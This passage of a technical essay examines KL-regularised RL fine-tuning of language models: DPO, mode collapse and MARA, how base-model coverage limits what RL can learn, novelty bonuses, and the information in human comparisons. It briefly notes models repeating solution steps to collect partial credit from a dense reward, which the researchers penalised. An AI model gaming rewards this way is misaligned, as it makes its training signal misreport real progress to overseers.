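Khalifa and colleagues bring the policy π closer to the target π* by minimising the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π). This averages over the target's texts, so it heavily penalises a policy that leaves some of them out. KL-regularised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the policy's own texts. As Lambert explains, this lets a model concentrate on one likely region of the target and ignore others. Khalifa and colleagues' algorithm samples texts from an approximation of the target, gives more weight to those that are rarer there than in the target,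 and trains the policy to make them more likely.

They compared this method with Ziegler and colleagues' KL-penalised method on 17 tasks, such as including a given word or writing positive text. The KL-penalised policies earned slightly more reward but produced less varied text. In one set of 10,000 texts that were supposed to be very positive, a KL-penalised policy wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" 4,418 times and another sentence 3,560 times.

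The reward in these experiments was 1 or 0, so the texts that earn 1 have the same relative frequencies in the KL-regularised optimum as in GPT-2. GPT-2 would have had to write the sentence about journalism in nearly half of its positive texts for the optimum to contain it so often. Training must therefore have failed to reach the optimum.

Korbak and colleagues cite Khalifa's method as evidence for their view. They argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without KL minimisation, while KL minimisation works well without reinforcement learning, so the good results come from KL minimisation. The repeated sentences weaken this argument, because the policy that produced them was also minimising a KL divergence from a varied target. Gao and colleagues' experiments complicate it too, since reinforcement learning did as well without a penalty as with one at the same distance from the starting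 model. A good target helps only if training gets close to it, and stopping early can sometimes replace a penalty.

### Learning the posterior from comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, is one of the direct alignment algorithms, which need no separate reward model. They start from the KL-regularised optimum, restore the prompt x, and solve for the reward:

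r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels. With A for the response that the person preferred and B for the other,

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β · log( π*(A|x) / π₀(A|x) ) − β · log( π*(B|x) / π₀(B|x) ) )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). DPO puts the trained policy π in place of π* and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the comparisons:

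loss = −log σ( β · log( π(A|x) / π₀(A|x) ) − β · log( π(B|x) / π₀(B|x) ) )

At the start, π equals π₀, so the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the difference between the log ratios is ln 4, or 1.39. At β = 0.1, the predicted probability rises to 53.5% and the loss falls to 0.63.

In DPO, the policy serves as the reward model and does not need to generate text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the loss includes the KL constraint through the reference model's probabilities. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF if people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts and the data contain enough comparisons of enough different responses.

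Real datasets compare only some of the possible responses, and the loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios of the two responses in each comparison. The loss falls even if the preferred response becomes less likely, provided that the rejected response's probability drops by a larger factor. The lost probability can then go to responses that nobody has judged.

### Why the reading suits text better than control

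The Bayesian view of fine-tuning comes from an older idea in robotics and control. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews work that treats choosing good actions as inference. An agent assumes that it will succeed at every time step, then calculates which actions would make success likely. The probability of success at each step is exp(r), as in Korbak and colleagues' derivation.

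When outcomes depend on luck, this approach can favour an action with a lower average reward. Suppose a robot can walk around a ditch for a total reward of −1, or try to jump over it. It clears the ditch half the time, for a reward of 0, and otherwise gets −10. Walking is better on average, since the jump's average reward is −5. But the formula's probability of success is exp(−1) = 0.37 for walking and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × exp(−10) = 0.50 for jumping. If both actions were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of jumping is 58%.

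The calculation goes wrong because conditioning on success also changes the probabilities of events that the robot does not control. Given that everything went well, the jump almost certainly worked. The robot then behaves as though it could choose the outcomes of chance events, which Levine describes as risk-seeking.

Levine solves this by fixing the environment's probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy vary. Jumping then has a value of −5, and the optimal policy walks 98% of the time. This is still variational inference, but in a random environment the policy generally cannot match the full posterior over everything that might happen.

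This problem doesn't arise when a language model writes a single response, because the result of adding a token is certain. Any distribution over complete texts is a product of next-token probabilities, so a sufficiently flexible network could match the posterior exactly. The problem returns when a user or a program replies partway through. Without Levine's correction, a support chatbot conditioned on a satisfied customer would plan as though its customers were unusually easy to please.

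An agent that starts from scratch can also have a prior. Levine uses a uniform distribution over actions and notes that a different prior can become part of the reward. The mathematics therefore applies to Walker, but a uniform prior over torques contains no information about walking, so the reward has to provide all of it.

Control researchers can obtain an informative prior by training a policy to imitate an expert. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows that such a prior can harm training if it is too certain. The experiment used a prior whose average actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and varied only how widely the actions spread around that average. As the spread approached zero, the KL penalty and the policy updates became very large, and training became unstable. For two normal distributions with the same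 spread and averages 0.1 apart, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats if the standard deviation is 0.1, but 50 nats if it is 0.01. A useful prior therefore has to be uncertain enough that the policy can move away from it where it is wrong.

### Where the analogy is loose

In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the evidence is something that was observed, but nobody observes O. The actual data are people's comparisons, which are used only to fit a reward model, and the formula treats that model's scores as exact. Two reward models that give the same scores therefore produce the same posterior, even if one was fitted to 500 comparisons and the other to 50,000.

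A fuller Bayesian treatment would track uncertainty about the reward and make the policy more cautious where the reward model had little data. Christiano and colleagues got a rough measure of this uncertainty from their three reward models, but used it only to choose queries. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) proposes a modified version of control as inference to handle a related statistical problem, in which the agent has to learn about an unknown system while acting in it. Language models have a simpler environment, but what people want is still unknown.

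The developer also chooses how strong the evidence is. A posterior normally narrows as observations accumulate, but in RLHF a developer narrows it by lowering β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing such settings. Khalifa and colleagues can calculate λ because they know what proportion they want, but a general request to be helpful has no obvious equivalent.

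Korbak and colleagues also mention that the Bayesian view did not explain a 2022 finding by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, that reward during RLHF grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. A normal distribution of rewards would partly explain this, because the posteriors for different values of β would then follow exactly this pattern. But Bai and colleagues measured a policy during training, before it had reached any of these posteriors, and the formula for π* describes only where training should end.

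A network may also be unable to represent the posterior. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a small β then favours collapse. Suppose the ideal posterior is both varied and always right, but training can reach only two other policies. The first gives varied answers, is right 99% of the time and is 2 nats from the reference. The second repeats one kind of answer, is right 99.9% of the time and is 20 nats from the reference. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the objective is 0.99 − 2β for the first policy and 0.999 − 20β for the second, so it favours the repetitive policy when β is below 0.0005.

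### A posterior can itself be narrow

Korbak and colleagues say that the Bayesian view explains why KL-regularised fine-tuning preserves a model's fluency and diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, accept the formula for the posterior but dispute that it protects diversity at the settings people use. If two responses have the same reference probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one is exp(100), or about 10^43, times as likely, so even a perfectly trained model would almost always choose it over the other.

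*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every action with nonzero probability under the reference policy keeps nonzero probability at the optimum. This gives little practical protection, because a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear.

When correct answers earn equal rewards, they keep their original proportions, however lopsided, at every value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse too, because they call a target diverse only if every high-reward response is likely. By Korbak and colleagues' standard, the penalty has preserved the original diversity. Much of the disagreement is about whether a developer wants to keep that diversity or increase it.

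GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Nearly all the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The researchers present this as support for their theory, but the theory predicts that the model should keep its original proportions of 1s and 2s. Unless the original model almost never produced a 2, these runs lost more variety than the target distribution required.

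Their remedy is to change the target. In Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the program picks the high-reward response z that is most likely under the reference policy. It then replaces the reward of every response y above a threshold with

r(z) + β · ( log π₀(z) − log π₀(y) )

Rare good responses get a bonus that exactly cancels their low reference probability, so all good responses are equally likely under the new posterior. With this reward, many of the runs learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often.

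They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on creative questions, using one reward model to score its answers during training and a second to rate the results.

| | Score from the second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

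GRPO and RLOO did not measurably reduce the number of distinct answers, given standard errors of about 0.25. A different measure of variety, based on how much the answers differed in meaning, fell under all four methods. The experiment suggests that MARA can improve quality and some kinds of variety, but it does not show a dramatic collapse in variety that MARA would need to repair.

MARA also weakens the prior's protection against wrongly scored gibberish. Among the three replies, MARA with a threshold of 2 and β = 1 would make gibberish as likely as the good reply, at 43% each. MARA is therefore safer with reliable checkers than with reward models, although the policy could learn rare gibberish only if it appeared in a training sample.

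Other evidence suggests that the usual penalty preserves variety only partly and can lower accuracy. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how training with checkable answers often makes a model more likely to succeed on one attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in several. Raising β does not fully solve this problem. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a coefficient of 0.04 delayed collapse in mathematics training but led to substantially lower accuracy. *ARMOR* (2026) measured the divergence in both directions and found that a stronger penalty greatly reduced KL(π ‖ π₀), while KL(π₀ ‖ π) fell much more slowly. The policies kept to outputs that were plausible under the reference model but stopped producing some of them.

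*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) helps explain why researchers report conflicting results. In its theoretical analysis of planning tasks, the penalty preserves diversity and can improve generalization when the base model is already capable, but it can prevent a weak base model from learning.

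## How the starting policy decides what can be found

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy does during training. If a behaviour has probability p, the policy needs 1/p attempts on average to produce it once. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 1%, the average wait is 100 attempts, although 37% of the time a run of 100 contains no success at all.

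The same p determines how far the policy has to move. As with checkable answers, a policy that keeps only the good responses, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the starting policy.

A behaviour that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as long to find, and costs another 2.3 nats to adopt.

The table compares a uniform policy over GPT-2's vocabulary with a hypothetical pretrained policy that gives each correct token 80% probability. A network with random weights behaves roughly like the uniform policy.

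| Policy and target | Probability of the target | Average attempts | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, one given text of 24 tokens | 10^−113 | 10^113 | 260 |
| Pretrained, the same text | 0.47% | 212 | 5.4 |
| Pretrained, one given text of 240 tokens | 5 × 10^−24 | 2 × 10^23 | 54 |

A computer that had tried a billion texts a second since the Big Bang would have tried only about 4 × 10^26.

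The last row concerns only one exact text, but most requests have many acceptable answers. The policy's coverage is the total probability of those answers. A model can have good coverage of the acceptable 240-token answers to a question even if it almost never writes any particular one of them.

### One sentence, several starting points

Clay and colleagues tested how much the starting probability matters by training language models to write an exact film line about life and a box of chocolates. The reward was sparse because only texts containing the complete line earned anything. The maximum was 1, with a deduction for extra words.

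They used four Qwen models in three versions each: one unmodified, one with supervised fine-tuning that made the line more likely, and one with training that suppressed it. They used 10,000 samples to estimate how often each version wrote the line.

| Model | Unmodified, before → after | Line made more likely, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
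| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

The suppressed versions all started at 0% and stayed there. The unmodified models differ in size and pretraining as well as starting probability, so it is fairer to compare versions of the same model along each row. Qwen3-1.7B reached 10.0% when unmodified and 98.7% when it started at 14%. Size did not make up for the line being absent at the start, since the largest unmodified model never learned it.

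Clay and colleagues count the 10.0% as a failure. They also describe the reward in that run as flat at zero, which is hard to reconcile with their own figure.

Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 training steps and then improved quickly. The slow start is expected, because few groups contain a success when p is low. In a group of eight attempts, a policy with p = 3.52% succeeds at least once 25% of the time, and a policy with p = 0.48% only 4% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that under GRPO, if all the attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the group's average and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group. Each success makes the next one more likely, so learning speeds up once it begins.

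The line may still have been possible despite its measured rate of 0.00%, since no successes in 10,000 attempts is compatible with a probability of up to about 0.03%. But if the line never appears during a training run, training proceeds the same way whether the line is very rare or impossible.

### Credit for getting closer

A dense reward gives partial credit, which can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. If the reward confirms each correct token before the uniform policy moves on to the next, each token in the 24-token text takes 50,257 attempts on average. The whole text then takes 24 × 50,257 attempts, or about 1.2 million, instead of the 50,257²⁴ needed without partial credit.

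Clay and colleagues based partial credit for the film line on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The reward was 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the length of the longer text. If the target were "a box of chocolates", then "a box of chocolate" would earn 0.95.

With this reward, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to 48.8%, and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 7.0%. Qwen3-8B and the suppressed versions stayed at 0%. Partial credit helps only if the policy can reach the target through a series of small improvements, and spelling is probably a poor guide for a model that chooses whole words. The reward also made near misses too attractive. The version of Qwen3-1.7B that already wrote the line 14% of the time produced fewer exact matches with this reward than with the sparse one.

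The second test used a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, for a total of 118. Both counts include x = y = 0, so the answer is 117.

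For the dense reward, a 32-billion-weight model checked each solution for five steps, from setting up the factorization to subtracting the double-counted pair. The steps earned 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, so that later ones were worth more. The correct answer earned 1, and an answer of 118 earned 0.6.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before | After, sparse reward | After, dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
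| Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Correct answer made more likely | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Correct answer suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The suppressed model's average reward still rose to about 0.6. A response gets that reward for answering 118, or for including all five steps with some other wrong answer, so the model probably relearned most of the derivation without writing 117 at the end.

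In these results, the dense reward made a rare success reliable. The unmodified model already solved the problem in 3.92% of attempts, which gave it a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. In both experiments, every policy that started at a measured 0% ended at 0%. Clay and colleagues present the results as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour the base model lacks, which is a broader claim than the results support.

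The starting probability doesn't fully explain the results either. With a sparse reward, a policy that started at 3.52% learned the film line, while one that started at 3.92% reached only 10.2% on the mathematics problem. The film line is always the same tokens, but many different derivations can lead to a correct answer, so one success on the mathematics problem probably does less to help produce the next.

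These experiments are also small, with one sentence and one problem, and the mathematics figures come from 128 samples. The dense reward required a known solution that someone had already broken into steps, and a penalty of 0.3 for models that repeated early steps to collect partial credit.

### Training on random rewards

Clay and colleagues also trained models with random rewards between 0 and 1. Other researchers had found that random rewards could improve Qwen models at mathematics, which seemed to make the reward irrelevant. Clay's team reproduced the improvement when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics prompts. But with 10,000 prompts on general subjects, the model barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

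The proposed explanation depends on the starting policy. A model samples its most likely answers most often, so those answers receive the most accidental reward, and a model that is already good at mathematics becomes more consistent. When the reward is unrelated to the answer, the average update to the policy is zero because the average of ∇log π is zero. Any such effect therefore has to come from chance in limited samples.

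The explanation fits Qwen better than the other model tested, a fine-tuned version of Olmo 3. That model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 86% to about 32% after training on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following hardly changed. If training merely reinforced the model's most likely answers, a model that was right 86% of the time should have become more reliable.

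### What coverage guarantees

Clay's results agree with a theoretical argument by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They define a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the KL-regularised optimum raises the probability of any response:

C = max π*(y) / π₀(y)

For a reward of 0 or 1 and a very small β, C is about 1/p, the average number of attempts until a success. A larger β lowers C. In the earlier example, with β = 0.2, the success rate rose from 1% to only 60%, so C is 60 instead of 100.

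Foster and colleagues count separately how many responses an algorithm has to draw from the model and how many of those it has to send to a judge or checker. They prove that if an algorithm can access the model only by sampling from it, the number of draws must grow at least in proportion to C, up to a limit set by β, no matter how the algorithm updates the policy.

Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number of human judgments needed, even where it cannot shorten the search. Suppose a program draws 10,000 responses and can detect that most of them resemble ones a person has already judged. It then only has to show the person the unusual ones. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that does this efficiently if coverage is good.

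They also show that, under stronger assumptions, an algorithm that explores token by token needs coverage only of each token, not of the whole response. The difference can be enormous, since the imaginary pretrained policy gives each correct token a probability of 0.8 but the whole 240-token text only 5 × 10^−24.

The proofs apply to a simplified class of policies, comparable to training only a language model's last layer. They do not cover training all the weights, which can change how a model generalizes from one response to another.

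### Why pretraining loss is a poor guide to coverage

The base model that predicts text best is not always the best start for reinforcement learning. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Pretraining reduces the model's KL divergence from its training text, which is an average, but a search for good responses can depend on rare cases that barely affect it.

They propose a coverage profile instead. Let π be the distribution of the training text and π̂ the model. Then

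Cov_N = the probability, for a response y drawn from π, that π(y) / π̂(y) ≥ N

This is the share of responses that the model produces at least N times too rarely, so lower is better. Chen et al. prove that it determines, up to constants, how far best-of-N sampling falls short of a given standard.

A hypothetical model A writes nonsense 95% of the time and otherwise reproduces the training distribution exactly. A second hypothetical model, B, reproduces 90% of the distribution almost perfectly but produces the remaining 10% a million times too rarely.

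| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, in nats | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Cov_100 | 0% | 10% |
| Attempts to find something in the rare 10% | 200 | 10 million |

Model B has the lower loss, and most users would prefer it. But if the solutions a later task needs are in the rare tenth, only Model A is a usable starting point.

In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, Chen's team found that the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. They also found that coverage predicted success over many attempts better than KL did. KL grew in proportion to response length, while coverage did not.

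Next-token prediction heavily penalises a model that gives real text almost no probability. Coverage therefore provably improves with fewer examples than the average loss needs, which explains why pretraining works as well as it does. This assumes that the pretraining text contains good responses to the task. Coverage is also hard to use directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the training text.

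### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens them

If the policy can learn only from what it samples, reinforcement learning might only make a model's occasional successes more frequent, which researchers call sharpening. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models with 7 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, programming and questions about images, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

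The trained models were better at one attempt, and the base models usually caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. One series of checkpoints from a 7-billion-weight Qwen model shows the pattern:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
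| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training can raise a model's average success rate while shrinking the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

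Of 30 AIME problems, Yue's base model solved 23. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model also solved 19 of those.

Lucky guesses could inflate such counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of software tests.

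The evidence that training removes abilities is weaker than the evidence that it adds no new ones. After 150 steps, the trained model roughly tied with the base model when each had 256 attempts per problem, and three of the six algorithms in the study produced models that slightly beat the base model on the Omni-MATH test. A clear decline appeared with longer training. The boundary between problems a model can and cannot solve is also not sharp. A language model gives every token some probability, so no answer is strictly impossible, and a problem that the model solves on 0.1% of attempts still counts as unsolved after 256 attempts 77% of the time.

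Yue and colleagues did find one method that extended the range of problems a model could solve. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues did not settle whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 paper arguing that it does if the long training is carefully controlled. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also links extended training to broader coverage, and finds that hard problems contribute most to coverage though they add little to the average score. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes many of the conflicting results to differences in how well the base model already suits the task.

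The problems that training concentrates on may matter more than how long it lasts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and it narrows the policy. When they trained a Qwen model on mathematics, pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

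They then updated the policy only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This is possible if wrong answers earn −1 and the program does not subtract the group's average. Each update then makes the failed attempts less likely, which shifts probability to other answers. After ordinary training, the model also solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but more problems went from solved to unsolved. Luck explains part of both changes, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row 60% of the time.

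In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems that the policy could barely solve or not quite solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher's written solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models and three tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. With reinforcement learning alone, the average fell by 0.5 points, but results varied widely: one model rose from 12.2% to 36.7% and another fell from 73.6% to 55.4%.

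Cai's method solved 226 of the 538 cases that the base models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, but it failed on 38 others that they had solved. A teacher supplied some of the solutions, so this does not show that reinforcement learning alone extends the range of problems a model can solve. It fits Yue's finding that new reasoning can come from imitation.

### Rewarding novelty

An agent can also search deliberately for behaviour it has not tried. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, used the model's own internal activity to recognise novelty. For each response, they averaged the network's last-layer values over all the tokens and compressed the result into a vector h of 512 numbers. Responses with similar content should have similar vectors. The reward for a response was then

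correctness + β · hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of h hᵀ over the group

The second term is large when h points in a direction that few other responses in the group share, and β here sets the size of the bonus. Suppose four responses have vectors of length 1, three of them identical and the fourth at right angles to the others, and λ = 0.1. The bonus is then 1/3.1, or 0.32, for each of the three and 1/1.1, or 0.91, for the fourth.

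Unlike an entropy bonus, this one depends on what the model learned in pretraining about which texts are really different.

On AIME 2024, a Qwen model trained with the bonus solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as one trained with GRPO alone did with 256. The bonus also removed the decline in pass@k at large k. Tuyls and colleagues describe the result as competitive with the base model at every k, so it is stronger evidence that exploration prevents narrowing than that it helps the model solve many problems the base model can't.

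### A few different choices

The newest study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), separates the steps of a solution from the choices between them. It compares a 4-billion-weight Qwen base model with a version trained with GRPO, on 120 AIME problems. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The base model wrote the solutions, but the trained model supplied the token wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next one. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the score to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the trained model's improvement. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the improvement by itself.

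The base model can therefore write nearly all of a better solution if something else chooses about 4% of the tokens, or about 250 in an average solution. The hybrid also kept more variety than the trained model and solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, although it had to run both models at every step.

Making the base model's most likely responses even more likely did not reproduce the improvement. The researchers used a method meant to sample responses in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability. It helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME. It also doubled the share of solutions that ended in repetition, so the result may partly reflect a poor sampler. Still, it suggests that training did more than increase the probability of responses that were already likely.

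Two other papers support the sharpening view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that a base model overtook its trained version when each had 64 attempts, but the result comes from a single checkpoint whose one-attempt score had risen only 2.1 points.

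The evidence favours the view that a sparse reward usually sharpens these models, most of which are small. It does not establish a fixed limit, because partial credit, a teacher's solutions and a different choice of problems have each extended what a policy could learn. Sharpening can also matter a great deal in practice, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right.

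### What games and robots had instead

Yue and colleagues point out that agents for Go and Atari games started from random behaviour, with no pretrained knowledge, and improved without any obvious limit. However, their problems were easier to search.

One reason is the number of actions available at each step. An Atari joystick allows at most 18, so a random agent makes a given sequence of five moves about once in 1.9 million tries. A policy that picks tokens uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary writes a given pair of tokens about once in 2.5 billion tries. Walker's torques are continuous, but similar torques have similar effects, so the robot does not have to find one exact action.

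Simulators also make it easy to collect many attempts. Christiano and colleagues' Atari agents took 50 million steps. Ziegler and colleagues' models practised about as much, generating 2 million continuations of 24 tokens, or 48 million tokens. They differed in how much of that practice could earn a useful reward. Reasoning models have since come to need more tokens per attempt. Zhang's trained model averaged about 6,500 tokens per solution, so 50 million tokens would cover fewer than 8,000 attempts.

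A reward that arrives only at the end can be enough if success is common. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself, so one side won every game even at the start of training. Random starts can fail in games too, as they did in Montezuma's Revenge, where success was not guaranteed in this way.

Starting from a prior also has a drawback that a random start avoids. Yue and colleagues argue that a language model's samples stay close to what it already does, and that those which stray far are mostly nonsense and receive no reward. Training therefore keeps returning the policy to familiar solutions. A dense reward could lead it elsewhere, but such rewards are harder to write for language than for robots. Walker's formula rewards every centimetre of forward movement without any information about how to walk, whereas Clay and colleagues needed the solution to their problem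 before they could reward progress towards it.

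## Which human judgments are informative

How much a reward model learns from a comparison depends on what the judge compares, and some comparisons teach it too little to be worth the judge's time.

### The information in one comparison

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If two hypotheses about what a person wants are equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which is right. The information in a comparison is the expected drop in this uncertainty once the person answers:

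I = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Here p is the probability that the person prefers A to B under one hypothesis, and both averages are over all the hypotheses. The entropy of the answer in bits is H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

Suppose a judge is equally likely to want a robot to be fast or to keep a good posture. Clip A shows a fast stumble and clip B shows a slow, upright step. A judge who wants speed picks A 90% of the time, and one who wants posture picks it 10% of the time. If we don't know what the judge wants, the chance of A is 50%, so the choice has an entropy of 1 bit. If we do know, the chance is 90% or 10%, and the entropy is 0.47 bits either way. The comparison therefore gives 0.53 bits of information about what the judge wants. If the judge picks A, the probability that they want speed rises from 50% to 90%.

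| Chance of picking A if the judge wants speed | Chance of picking A if the judge wants posture | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

A comparison can be useless because the judge can't tell the clips apart, or because the judge would give the same answer whatever they wanted. A near-tie that splits the hypotheses 60% to 40% carries about an eighteenth as much information as a comparison that splits them 90% to 10%.

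A comparison with an uncertain answer is not always informative. A single reward model that averaged the two hypotheses would predict 50% for the clips that look alike and also for the stumble versus the step. Several reward models, like the three that Christiano and colleagues trained, can distinguish these cases by how much their predictions differ.

Bits don't measure usefulness perfectly either, because an answer can settle a question that never comes up again. Lee, Smith and Abbeel explain in *PEBBLE* (2021) that the ideal measure is how much the agent would improve after training on the updated reward model. Nobody can calculate this exactly, because it requires an average over everything the updated agent might do.

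### Clips of a flailing robot

An untrained Walker jerks and falls. A person who wants it to walk and a person who wants it to do a backflip would find most of its clips equally bad, so it is hard to tell from a person's comparisons of those clips which of the two they want.

Lee and colleagues, like Ibarz and colleagues before them, argue that training needs many queries before it makes any progress because the agent starts out behaving randomly. Ibarz and colleagues addressed this with demonstrations. Lee and colleagues considered demonstrations too hard to obtain, so they let the agent explore before people labelled any of its behaviour.

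During this phase, the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

r(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

where s is the robot's current state and s_k is its k-th nearest neighbour among the states it has already visited. A posture unlike any earlier one is far from its neighbours and earns more. The entropy bonus of 2017 encouraged varied actions, but a robot can apply very varied torques while lying in a heap. This reward encourages varied results.

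The agent explores for 10,000 time steps before the comparisons begin. Each time the reward model changes, the program recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience, so the agent can keep learning from what it did while exploring.

In the main experiments, a scripted teacher supplied the labels. With 1,400 queries on each of three simulated robots, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method, given as many queries, did not match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button.

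Lee's team tested what each part contributed by adding the parts one at a time on Quadruped, a four-legged robot. Recalculating old rewards helped a great deal. Adding the exploration phase then sped up learning and improved the final result. The exploration phase also improved the 2017 method on Quadruped and Walker.

Lee's team attribute this to the teacher seeing more varied clips. But exploration also gives the agent practice at moving before the labelled training starts, and the experiments do not separate the two benefits. An experiment could separate them by showing the teacher clips from an agent that had explored and using the teacher's judgments to train another agent that had not.

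The scripted teacher probably makes random clips look more useful than they are, because it can rank two falls that differ only slightly. The researchers also acted as teachers, training a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 queries and Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200. The 2017 backflip had taken about 900 judgments, but the methods differ in too many ways to attribute the whole reduction to exploration.

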